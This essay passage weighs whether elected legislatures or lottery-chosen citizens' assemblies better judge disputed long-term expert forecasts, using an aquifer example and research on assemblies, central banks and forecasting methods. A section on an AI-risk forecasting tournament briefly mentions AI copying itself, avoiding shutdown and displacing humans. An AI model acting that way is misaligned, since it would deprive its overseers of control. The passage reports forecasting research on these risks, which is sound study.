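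Legislators who are not on the relevant committee usually follow someone who is. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed members of the U.S. House about their votes in 1969 and found that they relied heavily on trusted colleagues. In many parliaments the party tells members how to vote. Following others saves time, but a chamber of 101 legislators in which everyone follows one of two party spokespeople contains only about two independent judgements. It gets almost none of the gain in accuracy that large groups can have under Condorcet's theorem.

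Lobbyists also supply expertise. In 2006, the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy, in which interest groups give research and drafting help to legislators who already agree with them. On this account, a legislator who favours pumping would receive a well-prepared case for the optimist's claim, while one who opposes it would get help only if someone could afford to fund it.

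An elected legislature therefore depends on experts as much as the residents do, but it has permanent staff and longer experience. A region could lend the same analysts to a citizens' assembly, so the staff advantage doesn't come from elections themselves, but experience is harder to transfer.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and for two decades used it to study technical disputes. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. Congressional committees requested most of its studies. For each study, staff assembled a panel of outside experts and representatives of affected groups, and sent drafts to many reviewers. The final report usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

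The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sometimes studied questions that reached decades ahead. Its 1991 report *Changing by Degrees* examined how far the United States could cut its greenhouse gas emissions over the next 25 years.

According to John and MacAskill, the office produced 750 studies, and a 1990 survey by the Carnegie Commission found that 91 per cent of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful. They also cite an analysis that credits the office's studies of synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. Neither the survey nor the savings estimate measures the office's accuracy. Staff can find a report useful because it is clear, or because it supports what their employer already wanted to do. Congress ended the synthetic fuels programme in 1985, after oil prices had been falling for several years, so it might have done so without the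 office's studies.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the legislature's own costs. They withdrew funding from the Office of Technology Assessment, which had cost roughly $20 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Critics complained that its studies often took more than a year and arrived after the debate they were meant to inform. Some Republicans also thought it leaned left, partly because it had doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defence would work.

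Congress kept the Congressional Research Service, and the Government Accountability Office later took up technology assessment and set up a larger team for it in 2019. Other parliaments also have research units. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026), for example, published a research paper on whether to create a permanent citizens' deliberative body, drawing on scientific evaluations of two pilot projects.

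The office's history supports premise 6 in one respect, because it shows that a legislature can build a neutral body that collects the views of a whole field. The residents need this kind of help, and most mini-publics can't require it. But the legislature could also abolish the office in a single budget, so a critic who relies on such an office has to assume that legislators will keep it even when they dislike its conclusions.

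### Whether politicians read evidence better

Good advice helps only if legislators interpret it correctly. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested this on 954 Danish city councillors, whose councils run schools, elderly care and other services. The councillors first said whether they preferred public or private provision of such services. They then saw made-up figures on two providers and judged which had performed better.

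In one version, 107 parents were satisfied with the first school and 32 were not, while 47 were satisfied with the second and 9 were not. The first school had more satisfied parents, but the second had a higher satisfaction rate, 84 per cent against 77 per cent. Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private.

With neutral labels, about three quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. With the real labels, councillors whose views fitted the figures were right 84 to 98 per cent of the time, while those whose views clashed most strongly with the figures were right only 38 to 61 per cent of the time. Many councillors who could do the arithmetic therefore failed to do so when they disliked the answer.

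Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would correct this. In a further experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures about patients' recovery, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, they estimated from a statistical model that 77 per cent of the councillors most in favour of private provision answered correctly after one row, compared with 50 per cent of those most in favour of public provision. After five rows, the estimates were 92 and 42 per cent, so the gap grew from about 28 points to 50. When the public provider was better, extra rows made no significant difference to the gap.

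In the same study, 1,006 members of the Danish public also took the tests. Prior opinions influenced them about as much as they influenced the councillors, and the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. This is the closest thing available to a direct comparison of how well politicians and ordinary citizens read evidence. However, politicians may be harder to correct. *Biased by Design?*, a summary of later research, reports that they resisted attempts to reduce their biases more than the public did.

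The councillors answered alone, in an online survey about fictitious providers. A real council would have had staff to do the arithmetic and opponents eager to point out mistakes. The experiments therefore count against the idea that politicians personally handle evidence better, but do not test the legislature as an organisation. They also concern topics on which councillors had strong opinions. If a region's parties have never taken sides on pumping, its legislators may read the well data with as little bias as the councillors read figures about schools A and B.

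The officials who advise politicians also have biases. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed government staff, aid workers and researchers who had come to workshops on evaluating development programmes. Participants said how much effect they expected a programme to have and how sure they were, then revised their estimates after seeing results from new studies.

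If beliefs and errors follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule says that a person should move a fraction *k* of the way from the old estimate to the new result, where

*k* = (variance of the old belief) / (variance of the old belief + variance of the new result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to add four days of school attendance a year, with a variance of 4, and a study reports eight days. If the study is precise, with a variance of 1, *k* is 4/5 and she should expect 7.2 days. If it is imprecise, with a variance of 16, *k* is 1/5 and she should expect 4.8 days.

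In Vivalt and Coville's study, participants paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was. They also changed their beliefs more after good news than after equally large bad news. Vivalt and Coville estimate that, in their setting, these two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, and to state a range of plausible values 31 per cent narrower. Policymakers started with more optimistic expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But the researchers updated with similar biases, so specialist training did not obviously remove them. Participants came closer to Bayes' rule when they saw a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval.

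Elected politicians can still learn from research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other local officials were willing to pay for evaluation results, changed their beliefs after seeing them, and valued larger studies more. On average they did not value studies from rich and poor countries differently, although one kind might have been more relevant to their towns.

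In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Learning about the research raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. Unlike the Danish study, this experiment measured what governments did. But the advice was unusually easy to take, because a letter is cheap, few voters object to it, and the money arrives within months. A recommendation to stop pumping would be harder to follow, because it would cost farmers money now and protect the wells decades later.

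### Short horizons

Legislators may correctly judge which hydrologist to believe and still not act on her advice. John and MacAskill divide the causes of political short-termism into three kinds: lack of knowledge about the future, lack of concern for it, and institutions that punish politicians for acting on that concern. Elections are the best-known example of the third kind. Voters can see what has happened to the economy since the previous election, but they have little information about what a policy will do in thirty years, so a politician gains by producing visible benefits early and postponing costs. Official estimates of what a law will cost often cover ten years or less, which makes postponed costs easier to hide.

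Another difficulty is that no government can bind its successors. If farmers accept a limit on pumping today in return for a promised pipeline, a later government can cancel the pipeline. Knowing this, the farmers may oppose an agreement that would benefit them in the long run.

The best-known evidence about voters is a 2009 study by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, which compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If that is right, the government could have saved a great deal of money by moving funds from relief to preparedness, but it had no electoral reason to do so.

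The $15 figure is an average from past spending that was not randomly assigned, and the next dollar might achieve less. Voters may also have ignored preparedness because they never heard about it. Landa and Pevnick note that later studies have cast serious doubt on a related claim, that voters irrationally punish politicians for natural disasters and shark attacks. But those criticisms concern other evidence and do not show that voters reward preparedness.

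Elected governments sometimes impose early costs for distant benefits. In the mid-1990s, actuaries projected that Canada's public pension fund would run out by 2015. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, and the fund grew. Actuaries from both sides of the debate could calculate the shortfall, and all the main governments shared responsibility for the increase. In the aquifer dispute, the experts disagree about whether there will be a shortfall, so a reluctant legislator can easily justify waiting.

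Members chosen by lottery do not need to win an election, so they avoid one cause of short-termism. They may still care more about themselves and people they know than about people living fifty years from now. In the Finnish assembly in Satakunta, for instance, deliberation did not significantly change how members divided flood protection between generations.

### Whether elections prevent capture

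Guerrero thinks short horizons are one result of a larger failure. Voters don't have time to understand complicated policies, so they can't tell whether their representatives are solving problems. Representatives therefore have little to fear from voters and a lot to gain from wealthy interests, which can pay for campaigns, influence the media and offer well-paid jobs later. Guerrero concludes that these interests capture elected legislatures. Members chosen by lottery need no campaign money, and he expects their learning phase to remedy their ignorance.

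Landa and Pevnick accept that elections have these faults but argue that a lottery has them too and removes a safeguard. A wealthy group that can shape public opinion before an election can also shape it before a lottery. It can hire former members who voted its way, and future members will notice. An elected politician who sells her vote risks losing her seat, but a member chosen by lottery has to leave at the end of her term whatever she does, so she doesn't have to answer for how she uses her power over policy.

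There is good evidence that the prospect of re-election restrains politicians. In a 2011 study of audits of Brazilian municipalities, the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors who had reached their term limit.

Shorter terms would leave members chosen by lottery too little time to build corrupt relationships, but Landa and Pevnick argue that members would then depend more on civil servants, who know the subject better and can delay any policy they dislike until the members leave. Longer terms reduce this risk but give lobbyists more time to build those relationships. Training does not solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what it covers. Severe penalties for misconduct might deter corruption, but they would also deter cautious people from serving, so the panel would no longer resemble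 the public.

Their second dilemma concerns how much power an assembly has. Lobbyists ignore a weak assembly, and the government can too, but a strong one is worth capturing. Past mini-publics behaved well, but few people had a reason to corrupt them, so their record is poor evidence of how a lottery-chosen legislature would behave. The same warning applies to the panels in Oregon and Finland, which had little or no power to make law.

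Other critics doubt that random selection brings in the knowledge Guerrero hopes for. Only about 4 per cent of people invited to large citizens' assemblies agree to take part, and they may be more confident or more interested in politics than the rest. Matching by age and income does not correct for this. According to a review of Guerrero's book in Boston Review, wealthy groups could also flood an assembly with proposals at the agenda-setting stage, when few ordinary citizens would be paying attention, and rules against rewarding former members with jobs could protect elected bodies as well.

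Following John Stuart Mill, Greene argues that the conflict lotteries are meant to remove can protect a decision-making body from groupthink, because organised opponents have an incentive to obstruct the prevailing view. An opposition party might pay for its own review of the optimist's model just to embarrass the government. Residents chosen by lottery have no such motive, though the organisers could assign some of them the task.

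These arguments seem stronger against Guerrero's legislature than against a futures assembly that only gives advice. Landa and Pevnick themselves support advisory panels, because a panel's opinion can help voters judge their representatives, provided nobody treats it as final.

Their case for elections also has a gap when it comes to long-run claims. They argue that voters can judge results without understanding policies, which gives politicians a reason to use their better information well. That works for a tax that causes a recession next year. But if pumping groundwater draws seawater into the wells in fifty years, the legislators who allowed it will have retired or died, and the voters who suffer won't be able to vote them out. Auditors can catch a dishonest mayor within a few years, but in that time they cannot show that a legislature relied on the wrong hydrologist's forecast.

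So accountability may make legislators more honest about money but do little to help them choose between long-term forecasts. It could even make them choose worse if the more accurate expert recommends a policy whose burdens come early. Guerrero's critics show that he has not proved lotteries superior, but they have not proved that elections are superior, as premise 6 requires.

### Climate assemblies and government plans

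No study has compared the long-run results of decisions by lottery-chosen citizens and by elected legislatures. No modern country has a lottery-chosen legislature, and most of the mini-publics that have advised on long-term problems did so within the past ten years, so researchers can compare only what mini-publics and elected legislatures propose.

Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation*, read the climate policy recommendations of ten national citizens' assemblies in Europe and one organised by the European Union. They counted the policies that involved sufficiency, which means reducing consumption and production by changing habits and social arrangements instead of only improving technology. A shift from driving to cycling would count, but a more efficient car engine would not.

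Eight of these countries had also sent the EU a national energy and climate plan, so the researchers could compare the two sets of documents.

| | Citizens' assemblies | Government plans |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policies | 596 | 812 |
| Policies involving sufficiency | 240 | 66 |
| Share involving sufficiency | 40% | 8% |

The assemblies also relied more on regulation, which made up 34 per cent of the instruments they proposed for sufficiency, compared with 11 per cent in the government plans. The German assembly wanted a ten-year minimum warranty on electrical appliances, the Scottish one wanted a tax that rises with each flight a person takes, and the Spanish one wanted a working week of 30 to 32 hours, partly to reduce commuting.

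Average support for the sufficiency policies among assembly members was 93 per cent. This slightly overstates agreement, because Lage and colleagues removed the few proposals that less than half of an assembly had supported. The assemblies also differed widely in how often they proposed sufficiency policies, which made up 13 per cent of the Danish assembly's policies and 63 per cent of Luxembourg's. The Irish assembly made only four sufficiency proposals after two weekends on climate change.

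The contrast may have little to do with how members were chosen. Governments had to follow an EU template with chapters on renewable energy, efficiency and security of supply, but none on sufficiency. Their plans ran to 2030, while several assemblies looked as far as 2050. However, Lage and colleagues point out that governments' long-term strategies to 2050 rarely mention sufficiency either. They also suggest that assembly members worried less about lobbyists and re-election, but knew less about side effects and would not have to carry out their proposals. They leave later research to decide between these explanations.

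The comparison also uses the wrong body to test premise 6. Governments write these plans, and ministers and civil servants might propose different policies from those a parliament would. A fairer test would give a sample of legislators the same question, speakers and amount of time as an assembly.

Even a perfect comparison of proposals would show only that the two groups decide differently. A longer list of sufficiency measures is better for people in 2100 if the measures cut emissions at an acceptable cost and technology alone would not have been enough. Economists and climate scientists disagree about both points. Counting the measures doesn't resolve this, because it treats a bicycle path and a four-day week as equal.

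Some differences will remain even when the facts are clear. In a debate described in Wisdom of Crowds' *What if we fired all the politicians*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued that well-informed people in a room together can resolve most disputes, including many moral ones. The journalist Osita Nwanevu replied that many of the deepest political conflicts concern values, and that expert testimony cannot decide whether the state should be able to execute people. Similarly, a panel and a legislature could both be right about the hydrology and still disagree about restricting pumping because the panel cares more about people in fifty years.

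### What parliaments did with the advice

In Ireland and France, citizens' assemblies passed their conclusions to elected politicians. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as chair. From late 2016 to April 2017 it spent five weekends on the constitution's ban on abortion, which elected politicians had avoided reopening for years. A large majority voted against keeping the ban unchanged, and 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy.

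A parliamentary committee examined the question next and recommended repeal. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum, and parliament then legalised abortion on request up to twelve weeks. The assembly apparently anticipated informed public opinion well. But the main dispute was moral, so we can't infer from the result whether the members could have judged a long-run forecast.

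The same assembly made 13 recommendations on climate change, which a parliamentary committee then worked through. John and MacAskill say the recommendations substantially shaped the Irish government's 2019 Climate Action Plan. In 2021, parliament passed a law requiring the country to reach climate neutrality by 2050. However, 89 per cent of the assembly's members had supported a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming, which the 2019 plan left out. Farming produces about a third of Ireland's emissions, and farmers are a powerful group in Irish politics. But they might have been right about the cost of the tax, so its omission doesn't prove political capture.

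From October 2019 to June 2020, a French assembly of 150 citizens worked out how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They made 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter" to parliament, the public or the relevant ministries. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* calls the assembly a rather positive case, and warns that assemblies without political backing can make people trust politics less.

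Macron rejected three proposals outright, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and the government and parliament weakened others. The citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours. The 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours, and when the ban took effect in 2023 it covered only three routes. Oeko-Institut's *EU citizen assemblies call for more sufficiency in climate action plans* rightly cites the flight ban as an example of politicians adopting an assembly's advice, though parliament adopted a much smaller version. When members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it about 3 out of 10.

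These changes may mean that legislators care less about the future, or that they noticed costs that 150 people with a few months had missed. To find out which, someone would have to estimate what each rejected proposal would have cost and saved, and those estimates would depend on the same kind of disputed forecast that the assembly had faced.

These cases show that an assembly and a legislature can work together. In Ireland, the assembly put a difficult issue on the agenda, a committee of politicians examined its conclusions, and the voters decided. A legislature that reviews the residents' advice has a chance to correct a serious error about the aquifer, but it can also drop recommendations that would lose its members votes.

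### Whether an assembly might neglect future people

A critic of John and MacAskill has also used the Irish vote on abortion to argue against futures assemblies. Ireland's constitution recognised the right to life of the unborn as equal to the mother's, and the assembly recommended removing that protection. The critic asked why anyone who wants to protect future people should take this assembly as a model, since it had heard from women affected by the ban but the people whose lives were at stake could not testify.

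The assembly did hear the opposing case. The anti-abortion group SPUC, in *Bioethicist makes powerful stand for unborn babies at Citizens' Assembly*, praised a presentation by the bioethicist Dr Watt, who argued for the full human status of the unborn and took questions. Most members were not convinced, but they did not neglect the argument. The assembly also had no instruction to represent future generations.

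Whether the vote harmed future people depends on a disputed question in philosophy. Some philosophers think creating happy lives is good in the same way as improving existing ones. On that view, preventing an abortion can look as valuable as saving a life, though the argument is weaker if having this child means the woman won't have another one later. Others think an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone who already exists or will exist regardless of it. They can care about the water supply in fifty years without thinking that anyone has a duty to create more people. Opponents of abortion usually claim that a fetus is already a person with rights, which does not depend on either view.

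For premise 6, it matters more that a parliamentary committee, the voters and then parliament also supported repeal. If supporting repeal was a failure to protect future people, elected institutions failed too, so the case gives no reason to prefer them.

These replies do not resolve the critic's wider worry. People who don't exist yet cannot speak at a hearing or otherwise tell an assembly that it has ignored their interests. They cannot vote either, so a legislature has the same problem. John and MacAskill expect an explicit mandate to represent future generations to make members more far-sighted. Their evidence is indirect and includes research on proposals to give parents extra votes on behalf of their children. It will be hard to know how much difference a mandate makes until somebody sets up a futures assembly.

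### Delegating to central banks

Elected legislatures sometimes deal with their own short horizons by giving decisions to experts. The most common example is monetary policy. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once they do, it can create a brief boom before an election by letting prices rise faster than expected.

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon described this problem in 1983. In a simple version of their model, the government chooses inflation π to make the following loss as small as possible, where πᵉ is the inflation that people expect and *b* is how much the government values a boom:

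Loss = ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Whatever inflation people expect, the government does best by choosing π = *b*. But people can work this out, so they expect inflation of *b* and set their wages and prices accordingly. There is then no boom, and inflation is higher than anyone wanted. If the government hands the decision to a central bank that cares less about booms, and so has a smaller *b*, inflation is lower and no boom is lost, since none would have occurred anyway.

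In 1993, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. Adam Posen later objected that the independence and the low inflation might have a common cause, such as a banking sector strong enough to demand both.

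If the pattern reflects a real effect, elected politicians can improve results by limiting their own control. This counts against any version of premise 6 on which facing voters always improves decisions. But it supports delegating to experts, not to a random group of citizens, and the conditions for delegation were unusually good. Governments can state the goal as a single number, statisticians measure it every month, and a central bank learns within two or three years whether it has missed. Many central bankers wrongly expected the inflation of 2021 to fade quickly, and the error was clear by 2022. A water board run by hydrologists would get no such feedback about the next fifty years, and it would also have to choose which hydrologist to put in charge.

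### Choosing an expert and acting on the choice

Premise 6 conflates the ability to identify the better expert with the ability to act on her advice. A legislature might be better at identifying that expert but worse at acting on her advice.

Suppose the legislature has better staff and backs the right hydrologist 65 per cent of the time, while a panel with the power to decide does so 55 per cent of the time. Suppose also that when the legislature believes the pessimist, it restricts pumping in only 60 per cent of cases, because its members need farmers' votes, while the panel restricts pumping in 90 per cent. These four numbers are invented, but we can use them to work out how often each body makes each kind of mistake.

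| Mistake | Legislature | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Allows pumping when it will ruin the wells | 61% | 50.5% |
| Restricts pumping when the wells would have lasted | 21% | 40.5% |

In the first row, for example, the legislature has a 39 per cent chance (0.65 × 0.6) of believing the pessimist and then acting, which leaves a 61 per cent chance of error. If the two hydrologists are equally likely to be right and both mistakes are equally costly, the legislature does better, with an average error rate of 41 per cent against the panel's 45.5 per cent. If ruining the wells costs more than about 1.9 times as much as restricting pumping needlessly, the panel does better, even though it is worse at choosing experts.

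A critic could choose numbers that favour the legislature almost regardless of how much harm each mistake does. If its staff helped the legislature judge correctly 85 per cent of the time, it would make the two mistakes 49 and 9 per cent of the time, both less often than the panel. The experiments on politicians give little reason to expect legislators themselves to do that much better, but nobody has measured how much a good advisory office adds. Nor has anyone measured how often legislatures act on long-run warnings they believe, which may matter just as much.

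## Procedures that make overseers less dependent on persuasion

A panel or legislature could use the hydrologists' advice better if less depended on how well each presents her case. Reformers have proposed changing who testifies, what experts must put in writing, what they get paid for, and which question the overseers have to answer. Researchers have tested some of these ideas but have rarely checked whether overseers went on to back the right expert.

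### Choosing the witnesses

Members can't make up for a skewed witness list by weighing testimony carefully, and the evidence against premise 4 didn't resolve this worry. Organisers usually draw up the list. They know the field better than the members do, or can ask someone who does, but they may want a particular result. Members who suspect this may discount good testimony, as some jurors did in South Australia.

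One alternative is a balanced committee, in which opposing interests have to agree on the witnesses. The farmers' union and the towns' water company could each veto a hydrologist they thought hostile. This prevents either side from packing the hearings, but it doesn't protect anyone without a seat on the committee. If each side just nominates one expert, the members also can't see how the rest of the field is divided.

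Members can also choose which experts to hear. In the consensus conferences that Denmark began holding in the late 1980s, a small lay panel spent two weekends preparing, wrote its own questions and had a say in which experts would answer them. The Dutch citizens' assembly on climate, which met from January to September 2025, went further by letting its members decide, as far as possible, what information they wanted and which experts and interest groups to invite.

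*The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, describes a survey experiment based on this assembly. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that the members had decided which experts to hear. The other half read only that experts had informed the members. Comparing the two groups shows whether member selection makes the wider public trust the information more. Trust matters if a government is to act on the advice, but the public could easily trust likeable witnesses whose forecasts are poor.

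Members who choose witnesses also have to know who is available. They may ask for people they have seen on television, who in Tetlock's study were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. The shopkeeper who wants more pumping will ask for experts who agree with the optimist. A compromise is to let members choose the questions and the kinds of expertise, and then choose each witness by lottery from everyone who has published on the subject.

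Choosing expert witnesses by lottery works well when a large majority of the field agrees. If eight of ten hydrologists expect the wells to fail and the organisers draw three at random, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least two of the three will hold the majority view. A lottery works less well when the field is evenly split, because there is a one in six chance that all three will hold the same view. The residents would still need a survey of all ten to know how typical their witnesses are.

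### Making experts write down their disagreement

Courts in England and Australia can order rival experts to meet before a trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. Some scientists hold adversarial collaborations, in which opponents also agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. Agreeing on that evidence partly answers premise 2, because the residents can't judge the hydrologists' models but can tell whether the evidence both hydrologists named has appeared.

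Adversarial collaboration works best when the opponents can collect the evidence straight away. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes a collaboration on whether political ideology affects how readily people revise their beliefs in response to evidence. The opponents registered their hypotheses beforehand and tested them in two studies with 6,181 people in the United States.

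Even so, the opponents often come away with different conclusions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scientists asked said the experience had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24 per cent said it hadn't, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers, such as that they now knew when each side's theory held.

No study done now can settle what will happen by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full results of the follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven people who were sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven who were worried about it. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Participants summarised each other's views and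 looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas for such questions.

Sceptical and worried participants forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Expressed as odds, the worried group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

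Discussion probably contributed little even to that. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even knowing the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

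The worried participants' best questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Much of the dispute was about later dates, which no question about 2030 could settle. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

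So the residents shouldn't expect a joint statement to make the hydrologists agree, but it could show the residents that the dispute is about the clay, not rainfall or the towns' growth. It would also give them numbers to check, since an expert's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is.

Suppose the pessimist says there is an 80 per cent chance that the wells will fail, and that she would raise this to 90 per cent if a test well turned salty and lower it to 75 per cent if it didn't. These numbers are consistent only if she thinks the test well has a one in three chance of turning salty. If she has told the residents that it almost certainly will, the dentist can point out the contradiction without knowing any hydrology. However, a coached expert can make her numbers consistent, and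 consistent numbers can still be wrong.

### Experts appointed by the court

A judge who doubts both sides' experts can appoint one of her own. An explicit rule allows American federal judges to do this, but only about a fifth of those Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed for a 1993 report had ever done so. In those cases, the outcome nearly always agreed with the appointed expert's advice.

The best-known example concerns silicone breast implants, which thousands of women blamed for diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996, the federal judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. After two years, they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion in 1999. The panel could review studies of women who had already had implants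 for years, whereas a panel assessing the aquifer's next fifty years would have no studies of the outcome.

Appointing an expert removes the incentive to argue for whoever is paying, so the procedure mainly addresses premises 4 and 5. But it makes the choice of expert even more important. If hydrologists are evenly split on the clay, the judge will probably appoint someone from one camp, and the panel may simply follow that expert. It would be safer to ask the expert to explain the dispute and check both sides' factual claims, without giving a verdict.

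Australian courts developed another method, called concurrent evidence or hot-tubbing. The experts write a joint statement and then testify side by side. The judge takes them through the points they dispute, and each can answer the other directly. Judges who have used it often say it saves time and makes the disagreement clearer, but this doesn't show that their decisions became more accurate.

The experiments on two-sided debate give some reason to expect improvement, because a false statement is easier to expose when someone who knows the subject can reply at once. The method would work badly if one hydrologist were much quicker or more domineering than the other. The residents could reduce this advantage by first sending both hydrologists the same questions in writing and giving them equal time to answer.

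### Rewarding forecasts before the outcome is known

Both hydrologists could also make forecasts that can be checked soon. Useful ones are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding them, using the debate about AI risk as their example. They asked experts to draw a simplified network of questions, in which the answer to an early question changes the probabilities of later events. For the aquifer, an early question might be whether salt rises in a well near the shore, and a later one whether it reaches the wells further inland.

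Near-term questions give a panel a short track record on the mechanism in dispute, which helps with premise 2. They can also mislead if people start to manage the indicator instead of the underlying problem. A water authority that knows the region is monitoring one well could move the pumps away from that well and draw in seawater elsewhere.

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that won't resolve in time to score forecasts against the outcome. The organisers recruit two teams of skilled forecasters who can't communicate, and reward each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who thinks the other team is trying hard to find the truth does best by trying hard as well. On questions with known outcomes, Karger and his colleagues found that people rewarded this way were about as accurate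 as people rewarded for predicting the actual outcomes. They also had skilled forecasters use the method to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths different policies would prevent.

If both teams make the same mistake, the scoring won't reveal it. Suppose both teams rely on a textbook that badly underestimates how much water passes through this kind of clay, and so put the chance of the wells failing at 20 per cent. One forecaster notices the error and realises that the chance is really 60 per cent. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the other team will notice it too, so she expects its median to be

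0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

If her penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, she minimises her expected penalty by answering 30 per cent. It is then 0.03, compared with 0.12 for her honest answer of 60 per cent. The scoring therefore gives her an incentive to report only 10 points of the full 40-point correction from 20 per cent.

Organisers can make shared errors less likely by recruiting teams with different training, or by letting anyone who finds a mistake publish the evidence to both teams. They can't eliminate these errors, because the method's only source of information is the forecasters. The method also depends on each team expecting the other to try. If both teams expect the other to say 50 per cent without thinking, each does best by saying 50 per cent too.

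### Bonuses thirty years later

John's retrospective accountability scheme also pays people according to the judgement of others, but the judges live later and can see some of what happened. During its learning year, each futures assembly decides the bonus of the assembly that served about thirty years earlier. The scheme mainly addresses premise 6, by giving members chosen by lottery a reason to care about results that come after they leave office.

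If members expect the people of 2060 to judge them only by how 2060 turned out, they have no reason to think about 2090. Under John's proposal, the assembly of 2060 gets its own bonus from the assembly of 2090, partly for how well it judged its predecessors. It then has a reason to reward decisions that will still look good in 2090, so today's members have a reason to make them. The same reasoning extends to the assembly of 2120 and later ones.

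In an appendix to *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out when this chain holds. Her condition is

γ < 1 − δ

A one-dollar bonus promised for thirty years from now is worth 1 − δ dollars today. The discount δ combines impatience, the risk of dying first and the risk that someone abolishes the scheme. An auditor gets a benefit worth γ dollars from each dollar she awards to her predecessors, perhaps because she likes being generous.

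Suppose impatience reduces the value of a payment by 2 per cent a year, a member has a 70 per cent chance of living to collect it, and the scheme has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Then 1 − δ is 0.98³⁰ × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.19. If a member would lose friendships and favours worth $20,000 to her by choosing the long-term policy, her bonus has to be at least $20,000/0.19, or about $105,000. In Siegmann's model, auditors who can't tell whether a past policy was short-sighted pay the bonus anyway, so if they can tell only half the time, the bonus has to double.

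The condition on γ is needed because auditors may be tempted to give undeserved bonuses. An auditor who gives an undeserved bonus *R* gains a benefit of γ*R* now. To deter her, the next assembly must offer a bonus for honest auditing that she values at more than γ*R*, so the bonus must exceed *R* × γ/(1 − δ). But the next assembly may be tempted too, so the one after it must deter it in the same way, and the minimum bonus is multiplied by γ/(1 − δ) at every step.

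If 1 − δ is 0.19 and γ is 0.1, the required bonus falls by almost half with each step. If γ is 0.3 instead, the bonus grows more than ninefold in five steps, and nobody will believe that later assemblies will pay it. With 1 − δ at 0.19, the bonus shrinks only if auditors value a dollar of their own at more than five times a dollar given to their predecessors. John thinks most people value their own money at least several times more than a stranger's.

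Even when the condition holds, John admits that the scheme can settle into a bad equilibrium, a pattern that nobody gains by breaking alone. Each assembly might adopt the short-term policies it likes and give its predecessors a full bonus regardless of what they did, expecting the same in return. Or the assemblies might plan only ten years ahead, because each expects the next to reward that. And if everyone knows which assembly will be the last to audit, the scheme depends on that assembly's sense of justice, since no one will reward it for judging fairly. If earlier assemblies doubt that it will, the incentives break down for the assembly it audits and then, in turn, for each one before that.

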